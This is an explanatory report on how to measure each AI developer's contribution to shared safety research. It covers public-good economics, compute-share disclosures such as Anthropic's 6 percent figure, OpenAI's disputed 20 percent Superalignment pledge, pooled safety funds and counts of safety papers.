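# Measuring each AI developer's contribution to collective safety research

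## What a contribution to shared safety research is

AI safety research is research meant to make AI systems less likely to cause serious harm. It covers alignment (getting a system to pursue the aims its makers intend), oversight (having people or other software check what a system does) and interpretability (working out what goes on inside a model). Much of it happens inside frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division. These companies compete, but a safety method that one of them publishes is useful to all of them and to the people who use any of their products, so each has a reason to wait for the others to fund the research.

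Measuring what each developer contributes to safety research would show which ones contribute and which wait for others to do so. Governments could use the measure to set obligations, and developers could use it to agree on how to split the cost of the research. The first difficulty is that "contribution" can mean the resources a company puts in, the findings it gives away, the danger it removes or the sacrifice it makes, and a company can score high on one of these and zero on another.

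### Why safety research is partly a public good

Economists classify goods by whether they are rivalrous, meaning one party's use leaves less for others, and whether they are excludable, meaning an owner can keep others from using them. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel et al., 2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, gives an international example of each combination. An oil reserve is rivalrous and excludable, which makes it a private good. Ocean fish stocks are a common good because they are rivalrous but open to anyone with a boat. Academic journals and satellite networks are club goods because many people can use them at once, but their owners can exclude those who don't pay. A stable climate is neither rivalrous nor excludable, which makes it a public good.

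The resources that go into safety research are private. A chip running a safety experiment cannot serve customers at the same time, and a researcher employed by one company is not working for another. The research produces knowledge, which ten companies can use as easily as one. A company can keep a finding secret, but probably not for long. Blomquist and colleagues argue that advances in interpretability, or in robustness (a system's ability to behave well on unfamiliar or hostile inputs), usually end up shaping practice across the field, where open preprints and open-source code have been the norm. The company that did the work bears the whole cost and keeps part of the benefit. The rest is spillover, meaning benefit to parties who paid nothing. Developers free-ride when they choose to rely on others' spillovers, and if enough do, total investment falls below what would be best for all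 developers.

Safety itself spills over to outsiders, as knowledge does. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), an early statement of the underinvestment argument, uses cars as an example. Volkswagen recalled more than 8,000 vehicles in 2018 over a possible brake fault, and a car that cannot stop endangers people who never bought one. Economists call such an effect on outsiders an externality, negative when it harms them and positive when it helps. An AI developer can withhold knowledge by not publishing, but the safety of its systems still affects others. If those systems do not break into a hospital's computers, the hospital benefits, and so do rival developers, whose own customers might have been alarmed by a break-in.

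### Three developers and one unit of research

Suppose three developers, A, B and C, can each fund one unit of safety research. A unit costs 1 and, once published, is worth 0.5 to each of them. The group as a whole gains 1.5 from a unit that cost 1, so the research is worth doing. But the developer that funds it gets back only 0.5 and ends up 0.5 worse off. A's position depends on what B and C do:

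| Other developers that fund a unit | A's net gain if it funds | A's net gain if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.5 | 0 |
| One | 0 | 0.5 |
| Both | 0.5 | 1.0 |

In every row, A is 0.5 better off if it keeps its money. B and C have the same payoffs, so nobody funds anything and all three end with zero, although each would have gained 0.5 if they had all paid.

If each of *n* developers gains *b* from a unit of research that costs 1, the research is worth funding for the group when *nb* is greater than 1, but worth funding for a single developer only when *b* is greater than 1. Research with *b* between 1/*n* and 1 is therefore worth doing but goes undone. That range starts at 1/3 with three developers and at 1/6 with six, so more research goes undone when there are more developers. Counting the public's gain would make the loss larger. This calculation assumes that each developer decides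 once, alone and for its own profit; promises that depend on what the others do can change the result.

If *b* rises above 1, one developer will pay for everybody. The economist Mancur Olson called a group in this position "privileged" because at least one member wants the good enough to provide it whatever the others do. Blomquist and colleagues apply the idea to states, which might set AI safety standards for their own reasons and benefit the rest of the world as a side effect. The idea also fits companies, but an industry can do a visible amount of safety research and still do much less than would be best for the group. Suppose each unit of research costs 1, and the first is worth 1.2 to each of three developers, the second 0.7 and the third 0.4, since the easy discoveries come first. A funds the first unit for its own benefit, and B and C gain 1.2 each without paying. Nobody funds the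 second or third unit, though they would have brought the group 2.1 and 1.2.

### The part that pays for itself

Some safety work has no free-rider problem because the benefit stays with whoever does the work. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) gives the example of travel agencies that use AI chatbots to deal with customers. If one agency's chatbot gives unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking, that agency's reputation suffers. Each agency therefore has a strong reason to train this fault out of its own chatbot, and no other agency gains when it does.

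Tsoy's model puts this private work beside shared work in one market. A single provider supplies a language model to several competing firms. The provider first chooses how much safety training to do, then bargains with each firm over an access fee. Each firm then adds safety training on its own data, and finally the firms compete for customers. The amount of effective safety training behind firm *i*'s model is

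*k*ᵢ + (*n* + 1)^ρ

where *k*ᵢ is the firm's own training data, *n* is the provider's, and the exponent ρ discounts the provider's data because a firm's own data suit its tasks better. The *n* term appears in every firm's sum, while *k*ᵢ appears in only one. More effective training means fewer accidents and lower costs.

Competition generally pushes the firms to spend more on their private safety training than would maximise the industry's joint profit, since part of a firm's gain from lower costs comes from taking sales from its rivals. The provider may spend too little on the shared part, because the fees do not pay it for all the value it creates. It still spends something, because a safer model earns it higher fees even if accidents do not damage its reputation.

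This supports an objection to dividing up the cost of safety research at all, because much of that research pays for itself and a rule for sharing the cost would reward companies for what they were going to do anyway. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) gives three commercial reasons for a developer to do the work: a good safety record attracts customers and staff, research prepares a company for regulation, and some safety methods improve the product. The clearest case is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training shifts the model towards the answers they prefer. Researchers first developed it as a safety technique, but it also made chatbots far more helpful, and companies adopted it without urging. Of the 80 safety papers the study counted from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind between January 2022 and July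 2024, 31 were about improving human feedback, more than on any other subject.

The objection is right about that kind of work, and a sensible measure of contribution should not give full credit for it. But it may not apply as well to other safety research. Tsoy's model covers lower-impact errors and leaves out catastrophic risks. In the model, a customer pays the provider for shared safety, whereas a rival that reads a published paper pays nothing, so the funder's return on published research is likely to be lower than in the model. The commercial reasons also weaken when the payoff is further off. The 2024 study predicted that companies would favour techniques that are ready to use over speculative ones such as debate, in which two copies of an AI argue and a human judges. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), companies have less incentive to invest in safety when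 harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to their source. Many of the harms that most worry safety researchers fit that description.

The pursuit of profit can also lead a company to forgo safety work it would otherwise do. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) describes companies whose spending on safety research depends on whether it is a cheaper way to gain a market advantage than other research, though it acknowledges that making a product safer is, up to a point, the same as making it better. It draws on a model by economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric in which a firm that mainly fears failing for lack of profit takes less care than one that mainly fears a ruinous accident claim.

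There is little evidence on how much safety research pays for itself. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) said that direct studies of safety investment in the AI market were lacking, and that the case for expecting underinvestment rested on economic theory and studies of other industries. Tsoy's paper refines the theory but adds no such data.

Blomquist and colleagues see drawbacks in the public-good label even where it is accurate. Companies may invest less if they expect to pay for every advance themselves and still have to share it. Calling safety everyone's responsibility can also blur the duty of the few companies and states that create most of the risk. A measure that identifies each developer and what it did would partly address the second concern, but it would do little about the first unless it gave credit for sharing.

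### Inputs, outputs, outcomes and cost borne

People who argue over which developer does most for safety often have different quantities in mind. Inputs are the compute (the processing power of AI chips), money and staff that a developer puts in. Outputs are what the work produces, such as papers, tools and tests that others can use. Outcomes are how far the risk of serious harm falls as a result. Sacrifices are what the developer gives up for safety, in compute, revenue, time or competitive position.

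A developer's input is what it spends, and the cost it bears is what it spends minus what it gets back. In the three-developer example, a company that funds a unit spends 1 and gets 0.5 back, so it bears a cost of 0.5. A company that spends 1 on human-feedback training and earns 1.1 from a better product has the same input but bears no cost.

A developer could monitor its own AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) at great expense and publish nothing. Such expense is realistic. Anthropic screens every action that the agents on its main internal platform take, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026). About 30,000 agents were running there at any one time in August 2026, and the screening blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions that month, or over 21,000 actions. Anthropic does publish safety research, but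 another company could run the same system and tell nobody how.

| Measure | Reading for the silent developer |
|---|---|
| Inputs | High if the accounts class monitoring as safety research; possibly zero if they class it as a running cost |
| Outputs | Zero: no other developer learns anything |
| Outcomes | Less danger from its own agents, and no change in the danger from anyone else's |
| Cost borne | High: chips, engineers' time and slower work |

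Whether this company is a free-rider depends on which measure one uses. It may well have built its monitor from methods its rivals published, in which case it uses shared knowledge and adds none. But it also spends heavily to protect outsiders who will never know about it. Conversely, a small team that publishes an inexpensive, effective monitoring technique scores almost nothing on inputs and cost, but scores high on outputs and, if others adopt the technique, on outcomes.

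Part of the disagreement comes from the way separate efforts add up, and Blomquist and colleagues borrow a standard classification to explain it. Some goods depend on the sum of everyone's efforts, so it makes sense to ask what share each developer supplied. Their example is shared standards for assessing AI systems. Other goods depend on the single best effort. A breakthrough in formal verification (mathematical proof that a system behaves as specified) would serve everyone once one group achieved it, and a rival that spent twice as much and failed would have added little. Still others, such as disease control, depend on the weakest link, because one badly run project can endanger everybody. For these goods, a developer may contribute most by keeping its own systems under control, as the silent developer in the table has done. Counting only papers would miss this contribution, and counting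 only spending would not distinguish the breakthrough from the failed attempt.

### Why the question became practical in 2026

In September 2026 the heads of several rival companies called for slower AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, proposed that developers in democratic countries agree to limit the rate of progress, with outside evaluators working inside each company to check compliance. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX's AI division also said that development should slow (Los Angeles Times, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*). Altman added that measures such as monitoring and safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use) "have significant costs". An agreement to share these costs raises the question of how much each developer bears.

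In the same month, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gave a breakdown of how the company uses its compute. About 6 percent of the compute it used for AI research in a sample week in July went to safety, which appears to be the first such figure from any frontier developer. The figure measures an input at one company, and no rival had published one to compare it with.

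## Counting compute, money and staff

Input measures count the chip-hours, dollars or people that a developer puts into safety research. Supporters of these measures accept that inputs are not the same as safety, but point out that a company can count its inputs today, whereas a paper takes months to appear and a fall in the risk of catastrophe may never be observable. Inputs also come in common units. If Google and Meta work on unrelated safety problems, it is hard to say whose findings matter more, but an hour on a given chip is the same at both companies.

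Inputs suit a cost-sharing agreement because a company can promise them in advance. It cannot sensibly promise a discovery by next June, but it can reserve a fifth of its chips for safety research until then, and its rivals can make promises that depend on that one. If the company breaks its promise, the researchers who are refused the chips will know.

Compute is the easiest input to record, since every job runs on a machine that can log it. Dean and Larsen (2026) propose in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that each company keep a database of everything that runs on its chips. Each entry would list the type of work, the user, the type of chip, the model and data involved, and the GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is an hour's use of one GPU, the kind of chip that does most AI work). The company would then convert usage on different chips to a common scale, separate capability research (research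 meant to make AI systems more capable) from everything else, and publish the totals.

Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that developers should regularly report how they divide their compute between uses such as AI R&D, safety research and serving customers, and that outside auditors should check the reports. Lifland's aim is pacing, or deliberately slowing the development of more capable AI. A limit on capability research would do little if a company could carry on that work on unmonitored chips, so Lifland wants all of a company's chips accounted for. The same records would also show how much compute each developer uses for safety research.

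Auditors could still miss things. The forum post *Publicly disclosing compute expenditure daily as a safety regulation* accepts that companies would try to disguise spending on advanced AI as spending on other products, and relies on severe penalties for executives to deter them. It argues that hidden spending is much easier to detect than a hidden danger in the matrices of numbers that make up a model.

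Inputs also show a developer's priorities before there are any results. If a developer moves chips from safety research to a product launch, its input figures change the same week, but its list of safety papers changes perhaps a year later. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) reports that one of Anthropic's reasons for publishing a breakdown is that it shows where a company directs its resources and how that changes over time. Anthropic also hopes that better knowledge of inputs such as compute will make it easier to relate them to outputs such as capabilities.

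The argument depends on some relation between inputs and results. A low input figure doesn't prove that a developer contributes little, since some useful techniques take few resources to develop. But a company that commits almost no resources year after year probably isn't doing much of the research that the others rely on, and an input measure would show this earlier than any other measure.

### Anthropic's week in July

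In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed how much of its AI R&D is done by AI, how well it oversees its agents, and how it allocates compute. The compute figures cover 13 to 20 July, when safety received 6 percent of the company's AI R&D compute. According to Infobae, that share includes alignment, interpretability and evaluation tests.

Anthropic also gave a figure of about 12 percent, and press accounts disagree about what it is a share of. Reuters reported that the safety share rose to 12 percent for research carried out by AI itself. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* and Infobae give the same account. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) instead describes the 12 percent as the share of all R&D compute used by AI-driven research, in which case it would not measure safety work. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic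 says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, wrote for Bloomberg that between 6 and 12 percent of computing resources went to safety monitoring, depending on the type of research, but monitoring would be part of routine operations rather than research.

The account in Reuters, Business Today and Infobae is the most likely, because all three agree on it and Ghaffary's range also fits it, apart from the word "monitoring".

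If so, the two percentages limit how much compute AI-led research can have used. Let *a* be its share of R&D compute and *h* the safety share of all the remaining research. Then

12*a* + *h*(1 − *a*) = 6

Since *h* cannot be negative, *a* cannot be more than one half. If AI-led research used a quarter of the compute, *h* is 4 percent, and the safety share of AI-led research was three times that of the rest. This difference could arise even if Anthropic doesn't direct its agents toward safety more than it does its people. If people lead the large training runs, which use a great deal of compute for capability, those runs would lower the safety share of everything outside the agents' work.

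Anthropic called its figures conservative because, when research advanced safety and capability equally, it counted the compute as capability compute. The effect depends on how much of this mixed work there was. For example, if 10 of every 100 chip-hours were mixed, splitting them evenly would raise a safety share of 6 percent to 11 percent. Developers that draw the line between safety and capability in different places could therefore report very different shares for the same work.

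Anthropic acknowledges other limits. Business Today reports the company's caution that some safety research relies more on human expertise than on computing power, and that companies have no standard method for producing such figures. Anthropic also sees a risk in using AI systems to evaluate AI-produced work. According to Infobae, the company also notes that safety research usually needs less compute than training very large models.

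Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated the share of three companies' R&D compute spending that went to the final training runs of released models. The share was 9.6 percent at OpenAI in 2024, or about $500 million out of $5 billion. It was 12.3 percent at Z.ai and 22.6 percent at MiniMax, two smaller Chinese developers. The rest paid for experiments at various scales, artificial training data, basic research and models that the companies never released.

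If Anthropic's spending had the same pattern, leaving out final training runs would raise its safety share from 6 percent to somewhere between 6.6 and 7.8 percent. The size of final runs therefore explains only a little of the gap between safety and capability, though some of the other experiments are also large, so run size may explain more than this calculation allows. Denain and Wu also measured spending rather than the calculations the chips performed. Experiments keep chips less busy than final training runs do, because jobs fail and chips wait between runs. Chip-hours include that idle time, so if safety research consists mostly of experiments, its share of the actual calculations may be lower than its share of the hours.

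Figures from a single week can also be misleading. If a company moves chips from serving customers to R&D for a few days to finish a training run, total R&D compute goes up and the safety share goes down, although nobody has cut safety work. A series of figures over many months would deal with this, and Reuters reports that Anthropic intends to publish its measures regularly. Anthropic also plans to let independent evaluators from several organisations work inside the company and monitor figures of this kind.

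### OpenAI's 20 percent pledge

Anthropic reported what it had already done, whereas OpenAI had made a promise about the future three years earlier. The outcome of that promise shows how much its wording mattered.

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder and the chief scientist at the time, led it with Jan Leike, an OpenAI researcher. OpenAI promised to dedicate 20 percent of the compute it had "secured to date" to the problem over the next four years. In May 2024 both leaders left and the company dissolved the team.

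Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, a Fortune article, cited half a dozen people familiar with the team's work who said that OpenAI never gave it anything close to 20 percent of the compute secured as of July 2023. They said the team received a much smaller amount through the company's ordinary budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra chips between those reviews, but the leadership routinely turned down the team's requests. The team published a paper in December 2023 on getting a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source said that the lack of compute held back its more ambitious ideas.

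All of these people spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company, and OpenAI did not answer Fortune's questions. Five said the shortage grew worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to remove Sam Altman as chief executive and the staff revolted, but another said it had been there from the beginning. They agreed that the team was short of compute, and Leike said publicly when he resigned that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

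In the summer of 2024, OpenAI told US senators, in reply to their questions, that it had committed at least 20 percent of the compute it had secured to AI safety over a multi-year period. It said that it had always meant this for safety work across the whole company, not for one team, and that it was still keeping the commitment.

The original announcement gives some support to both sides. In one passage, OpenAI said it was starting a new team and dedicating 20 percent of its secured compute to "this effort", which most readers took to mean the team. In another, it described the team as its main bet in basic research and said it expected many other teams to contribute. OpenAI's position on who should get the chips is therefore defensible, but the change in what the chips were for is harder to defend. In the announcement, OpenAI dedicated them to the alignment of superintelligent systems.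 In its reply to the senators, it referred to AI safety in general, which could include work to stop present chatbots from giving harmful answers. The period also changed from four years to a vaguer "multi-year period".

Even with the purpose settled, the promise had several possible sizes. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody ever told the team whether it meant 20 percent in each of four years, 5 percent in each of four years, or 1 or 2 percent at first with most of the chips in the final year. The difference is large because AI companies add chips so quickly. Take a company that has 100 chips when it makes such a promise and doubles its stock every year, so that it has 800 in the fourth year:

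| What the company sets aside | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Chip-years in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent of all its chips each year | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 300 |
| 20 percent of the original 100 each year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| 5 percent of the original 100 each year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| Most of the chips in the final year | 1 | 1 | 1 | 17 | 20 |

The most generous interpretation gives 15 times as much compute as the least generous. The company uses 1,500 chip-years over the four years, so the 20 chip-years in the last two rows are 1.3 percent of its compute. OpenAI's words "secured to date" exclude compute the company secured later, although many people thought the pledge covered it. The senators asked about 20 percent of OpenAI's computing resources without mentioning a date.

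If OpenAI always intended to provide most of the chips late, it has until July 2027 to keep its promise, and the shortage in the first ten months did not break it. But such a plan would normally come with a schedule, and according to Kahn's source the team never had clear terms. It would also have been an odd plan for a research programme meant to solve its problem within four years, because chips that arrive in the last months come too late for most of the experiments.

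A usable pledge would state the total that the percentage is based on, the period it covers, the purpose of the compute and who can use it. Anthropic's 6 percent meets more of these conditions than OpenAI's 20 percent because it has a named total and exact dates. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic discussed reserving resources for safety work as one possible use of compute tracking, but a report on one past week does not commit the company to anything.

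### How large a share

Proposals for a minimum share go well above 6 percent. In 2024 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, and co-authors called in the journal *Science* on large technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI R&D budgets to safety and ethical use. They argued that companies were spending vast resources on making AI more powerful and far less on making it safe, and estimated that only 1 to 3 percent of AI publications were about safety. The one-third figure is a judgement, and no calculation shows that a quarter would be too little or a half wasteful. It also covers more than safety research, because ethical use includes matters such as fairness.

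A proposal from November 2026 calls for developers to devote 25 percent of their compute to safety by the time their models score 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests of AI ability. The 25 percent figure is based on an analogy with the cost of safety at a nuclear plant.

Nuclear costs may be a fair guide to how much a developer should spend on safety in total, since people accept that a plant that can harm its neighbours should cost more than one that only produces electricity. But nuclear operators spend most of their safety money on their own plants, for example on containment buildings, backup cooling and inspections. This is closer to a developer monitoring its own agents than to research that rivals can use, so nuclear costs may be a poor guide to how much of a developer's safety spending should go to shared research.

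Linking the share to a capability level puts the burden on the developers closest to danger, which seems right if more capable models are riskier. But it also lets slower developers wait. A company two years behind need not contribute anything until it reaches the threshold, and by then it can read what the leaders published on the way there. A flat share that applies to everyone from the start, like the one-third proposed in *Science*, gives developers less room to wait, but it requires small developers with weak models to contribute as if they posed the same danger.

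Another weakness of any minimum share is that a company can reach it by doing less of something else. In the example disclosures that Dean and Larsen give, pacing cuts capability research from 66 percent of a company's compute to 20 percent, and 51 percent goes to serving customers. Suppose the company spends 4 percent of its compute on safety in both cases. Before the cut, safety is 4 parts out of 70, or 5.7 percent of its research compute. Afterwards it is 4 parts out of 24, or 16.7 percent. The share almost triples, but safety researchers get no more compute. Anthropic says it would expect its own figures to shift if developers coordinated on pacing, and part of that shift would come from the drop in capability research. Less capability research may well make the world safer, but it does not give other developers any new safety methods.

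The more detailed proposals combine minimums with limits. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, for instance, suggests that at least 70 percent of compute might go to outside customers and at least 25 percent to safety research done in the open, leaving no more than 5 percent for everything else.

### Money, staff and pooled funds

For a cost-sharing agreement, the amount a company spends on compute for safety research may matter more than the share of its compute used for it. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on the AI industry, estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute in 2025. If its 6 percent safety share from July 2026 had applied throughout 2025, Anthropic would have spent about $250 million on compute for safety research. MiniMax spent $142 million on all its R&D compute in the first nine months of 2025, equivalent to about $190 million over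 a year, so it could not have matched the $250 million even by devoting all of its R&D compute to safety.

Comparing amounts across the largest developers is harder, because outsiders have to estimate the totals. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* suggests that OpenAI used about 10 to 15 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, counting research, training and serving customers. A developer of that size that put 5 percent of its compute into safety would be using 0.5 to 0.75 percent of the world's supply. That uncertainty could hide the difference between two developers that put 5 and 7 percent of their compute into safety.

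Companies that sell shares to the public provide better totals. Denain and Wu took the R&D compute spending of MiniMax and Z.ai from documents the companies published before listing in Hong Kong in January 2026, and they expect more such evidence when OpenAI, SpaceX and Anthropic go public. Epoch AI used the same documents to divide the two companies' costs into R&D compute, other compute, staff and everything else, with no separate category for safety. Such audited accounts can therefore confirm a company's total research spending, but the safety share still depends on the company's own classification.

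For years, staff numbers were the only figure outsiders could collect, but they depend on how safety researchers are counted. OpenAI's Superalignment team had about 25 people left when the company dissolved it and moved them to other parts of the company. A count of named safety teams would record a loss of 25 safety researchers that day, even if half of them continued the same work. Counting people by the work they do would avoid this error, but someone inside the company would have to decide how much of each engineer's week is safety research, and developers have an obvious reason to be generous. An engineer who spends one day a week testing a new model for dangerous abilities could be counted as one safety researcher, a fifth of one, or none.

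Contributions to pooled funds are easier to verify, because the money leaves the company and pays for research that outsiders do. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded, launched an AI Safety Fund in October 2023 with more than $10 million from the companies and several philanthropic donors. The announcement did not say how much each company gave, so the fund is of little use for comparing their contributions.

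The UK government's AI Security Institute opened a similar fund, the Alignment Project, in July 2025 with £15 million from a coalition of governments, companies and charities. In February 2026 OpenAI added £5.6 million, which helped raise the total to £27 million. OpenAI's contribution is public and worth about $7.5 million, or roughly 0.15 percent of the $5 billion that Denain and Wu estimate it spent on R&D compute in 2024.

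Pooled funds are tiny compared with developers' in-house spending. At its launch, the entire AI Safety Fund was about 4% of the $250 million estimate for Anthropic's safety compute. But a dollar in a pooled fund may contribute more to collective safety research. The funder keeps no special claim on the findings and the researchers usually publish, whereas a developer recoups some of its internal spending through better products.

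The largest sum linked to any developer is also the hardest to interpret. In October 2025 the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, announced that it would commit $25 billion in total to health and to technical solutions for "AI resilience", meaning protection against harm from AI. It did not say how much each would receive. If even a tenth goes to resilience, it will far exceed the two pooled funds, but resilience work may include defences against cyberattacks and biological threats as well as research on making AI systems themselves safe. It is also unclear whether the money should count as OpenAI's contribution. The foundation's wealth comes mostly from its stake in the company, but its grants do not take chips or researchers away from the company's products, as an internal safety programme does.

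### When research needs people more than chips

Compute, money and headcount can put the same projects in opposite orders, because safety research varies a great deal in what it uses. Consider two invented teams. One trains large models to check the work of other models, and has 10 researchers and $40 million of compute a year. The other tries to prove mathematically when such checking can be relied on, and has 40 researchers and $2 million of compute. Let each researcher cost $1 million a year:

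| | Training team | Proof team |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | $40 million | $2 million |
| Staff | 10 | 40 |
| Total cost | $50 million | $42 million |

The training team contributes 20 times as much as the proof team by compute, but a quarter as much by headcount. The two teams contribute similar amounts by total cost, since it is the only one of these measures that counts both chips and people.

Epoch AI's cost breakdowns give some idea of how much a compute figure leaves out at real companies:

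| Share of total expenses | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | Z.ai, first half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R&D compute | 42% | 45% | 59% |
| Compute for serving customers | 28% | 12% | 3% |
| Staff | 30%, including other costs | 15% | 23% |
| Other | | 27% | 15% |

The Anthropic column rests on press reports of the company's own projections, and Epoch AI regards it as somewhat speculative. It also combines staff with other costs, so the 30 percent is an upper limit for staff. R&D compute costs about three times as much as staff at MiniMax, two and a half times as much at Z.ai, and at least 1.4 times as much at Anthropic. Staff are still a large cost, which a measure that counts only chips leaves out.

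How much this matters depends on how unevenly a developer spreads its people. Imagine an R&D budget in which compute costs twice as much as staff. Safety gets 6 percent of the compute and 20 percent of the researchers. Its share of the budget is then

(2 × 6 + 20) / 3 ≈ 10.7 percent

which is nearly double the compute figure. So a developer could truthfully tell the public that safety gets 6, 11 or 20 percent of its research effort. The same arithmetic shows how far such a company is from the third proposed in *Science*. With safety at 6 percent of compute, it would have to put 88 percent of its researchers on safety to bring the budget share up to 33 percent. In practice no developer could meet a budget target of that size without moving a great many chips.

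Some rules now under discussion would barely count staff. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, treat work that needs little compute as negligible. This makes sense for their purpose, which is to limit the compute that companies use to improve their models, because an activity that uses hardly any cannot exceed the limit by much. Applied to safety research, the same rule would give the proof team almost no credit for 40 people's work. Companies' pacing records can supply the compute part of a contribution measure, but somebody would have to add the staff costs.

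The gap between compute and staff may narrow as AI takes over more of the research. Anthropic rates its work on a scale from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works fully on its own. By August 2026, 26 percent of the company's AI R&D had reached AL4, where Claude, Anthropic's AI, can complete most of a task from a short instruction while a person oversees it. Business Today reports that the figure was below 1 percent in February.

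AI agents that run experiments or write code use compute to do work that researchers were once paid to do. If a proof team replaced 20 of its 40 mathematicians with agents, its headcount would halve and its compute would rise, though it might prove as much as before. Compute would then become a better measure of safety research than it is now, and staff numbers a worse one. A company could also change its safety effort much faster, since it can reassign thousands of agents in an afternoon. Annual figures would miss most of these changes, and figures from a sample week might too.

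## Counting published research that others can use

A company's compute, money and staff benefit other developers only through the research they produce, and only if the company releases it. Supporters of output measures therefore argue that a company's contribution to a shared effort is what the others receive. In the three-developer example, a unit of research was worth 0.5 to each developer, so the group gains 1.5 if the funder publishes it, but only the funder gains 0.5 if it stays secret. If a company spent a billion dollars developing a safety method in private, its rivals would still have to develop the method themselves.

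Private work can still protect outsiders, as the silent developer's monitoring does. But a company that only makes its own products safe is doing what people expect of any manufacturer.

Anyone can count published papers without a company's permission, and experts can read a paper and judge it, which they cannot do with a total of chip-hours. Counting could also encourage companies to share more of their work. Zach Stein-Perlman, who evaluated AI companies through a project called AI Lab Watch, compiled *List of AI safety papers from companies, 2023–2024* partly in the hope that they would publish more good safety research.

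### Counting papers

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, an early count by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, found 80 safety papers by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The researchers searched company websites and a preprint server, and included a paper if it appeared on a company's website or if its first author worked for the company. They sorted the papers into eleven topics. Human feedback was the largest, followed by interpretability with 24 percent, robustness with 13 percent and tests for dangerous properties with 11 percent. Only one paper was about "model organisms", simple models deliberately trained to misbehave so that researchers can study the fault. None was about risks from AI systems interacting with each other, or about keeping a model under control when it may be working against its developer.

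The companies specialised in different topics. Anthropic wrote 12 of the interpretability papers, though the study gives the total for that topic as 17 in one place and 19 in another. The lower figure may predate a correction. The first version of *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* counted only 61 papers because of a coding error, and fixing it raised the total by almost a third.

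The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which the non-profit grades developers on safety, extends Stein-Perlman's list to May 2026 and covers more companies. The extended list includes published work that could plausibly help prevent large-scale harm from misuse of AI or from AI that pursues the wrong aims. It leaves out capability research, papers on models that make up facts, and model cards, the documents companies release with new models.

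| Developer | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January to May 2026 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7 | 11 | 20 | 8 | 46 |
| Google DeepMind | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 | 40 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 12 | 9 | 5 | 28 |
| Meta | 0 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Alibaba | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Mistral | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Google DeepMind published more than half of the 2023 total and Anthropic almost half of the 2025 total. The counts are small, so a few decisions about what to include could change the order. In 2024, for example, OpenAI's count differed by one paper from both Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's. The table also doesn't adjust for company size. Stein-Perlman thought that a smaller company deserved more credit for the same amount of research, but found size too hard to measure.

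The order changes again if one counts only papers at the main machine-learning conferences. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* used a language model to screen the titles and abstracts of all 55,794 papers that three such conferences accepted from 2019 to 2026, and classified 2,328 as safety papers. Google DeepMind had at least one author on 107 of these, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51. OpenAI is ahead of Anthropic here but well behind it in the Future of Life Institute's count. One likely reason is that conference counts leave out preprints, reports and blog posts, where much safety research appears.

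The conference figures also show that most of the published research comes from outside these three companies. Even if no paper had authors from two of them, the three together would account for 232 papers, or about a tenth of the total. The true share may be slightly higher because the study missed an estimated 10 percent of affiliations. Safety papers rose from 0.3 percent of accepted papers in 2019 to 8.3 percent in 2026, and most of the growth came from researchers with no link to the safety organisations and funders that the study tracked.

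### Safety as a share of what a company publishes

A count of safety papers doesn't show how much else a company publishes. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) estimates safety's share of each company's published research from publication titles. It covers 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, going back to 2016, 86 from Anthropic's, going back to 2021, and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's publications index, which starts in 2023. A language model from Google read each title and estimated the probability that the work was about safety, capabilities or something else.

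The author rounded each title's safety probability to yes or no, so a title with a probability of 0.55 counted as much as one with 0.99. The author then fitted a separate regression curve, built from joined segments, to each company's results and calculated 90 percent confidence intervals. Each curve estimates the chance that a publication from a given date is about safety.

OpenAI's safety share rose over time, Google DeepMind's rose slightly, and Anthropic's clearly fell, which surprised the author. The author concluded that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company dates mostly from around 2023, and that someone looking only at current output might rank it level with OpenAI.

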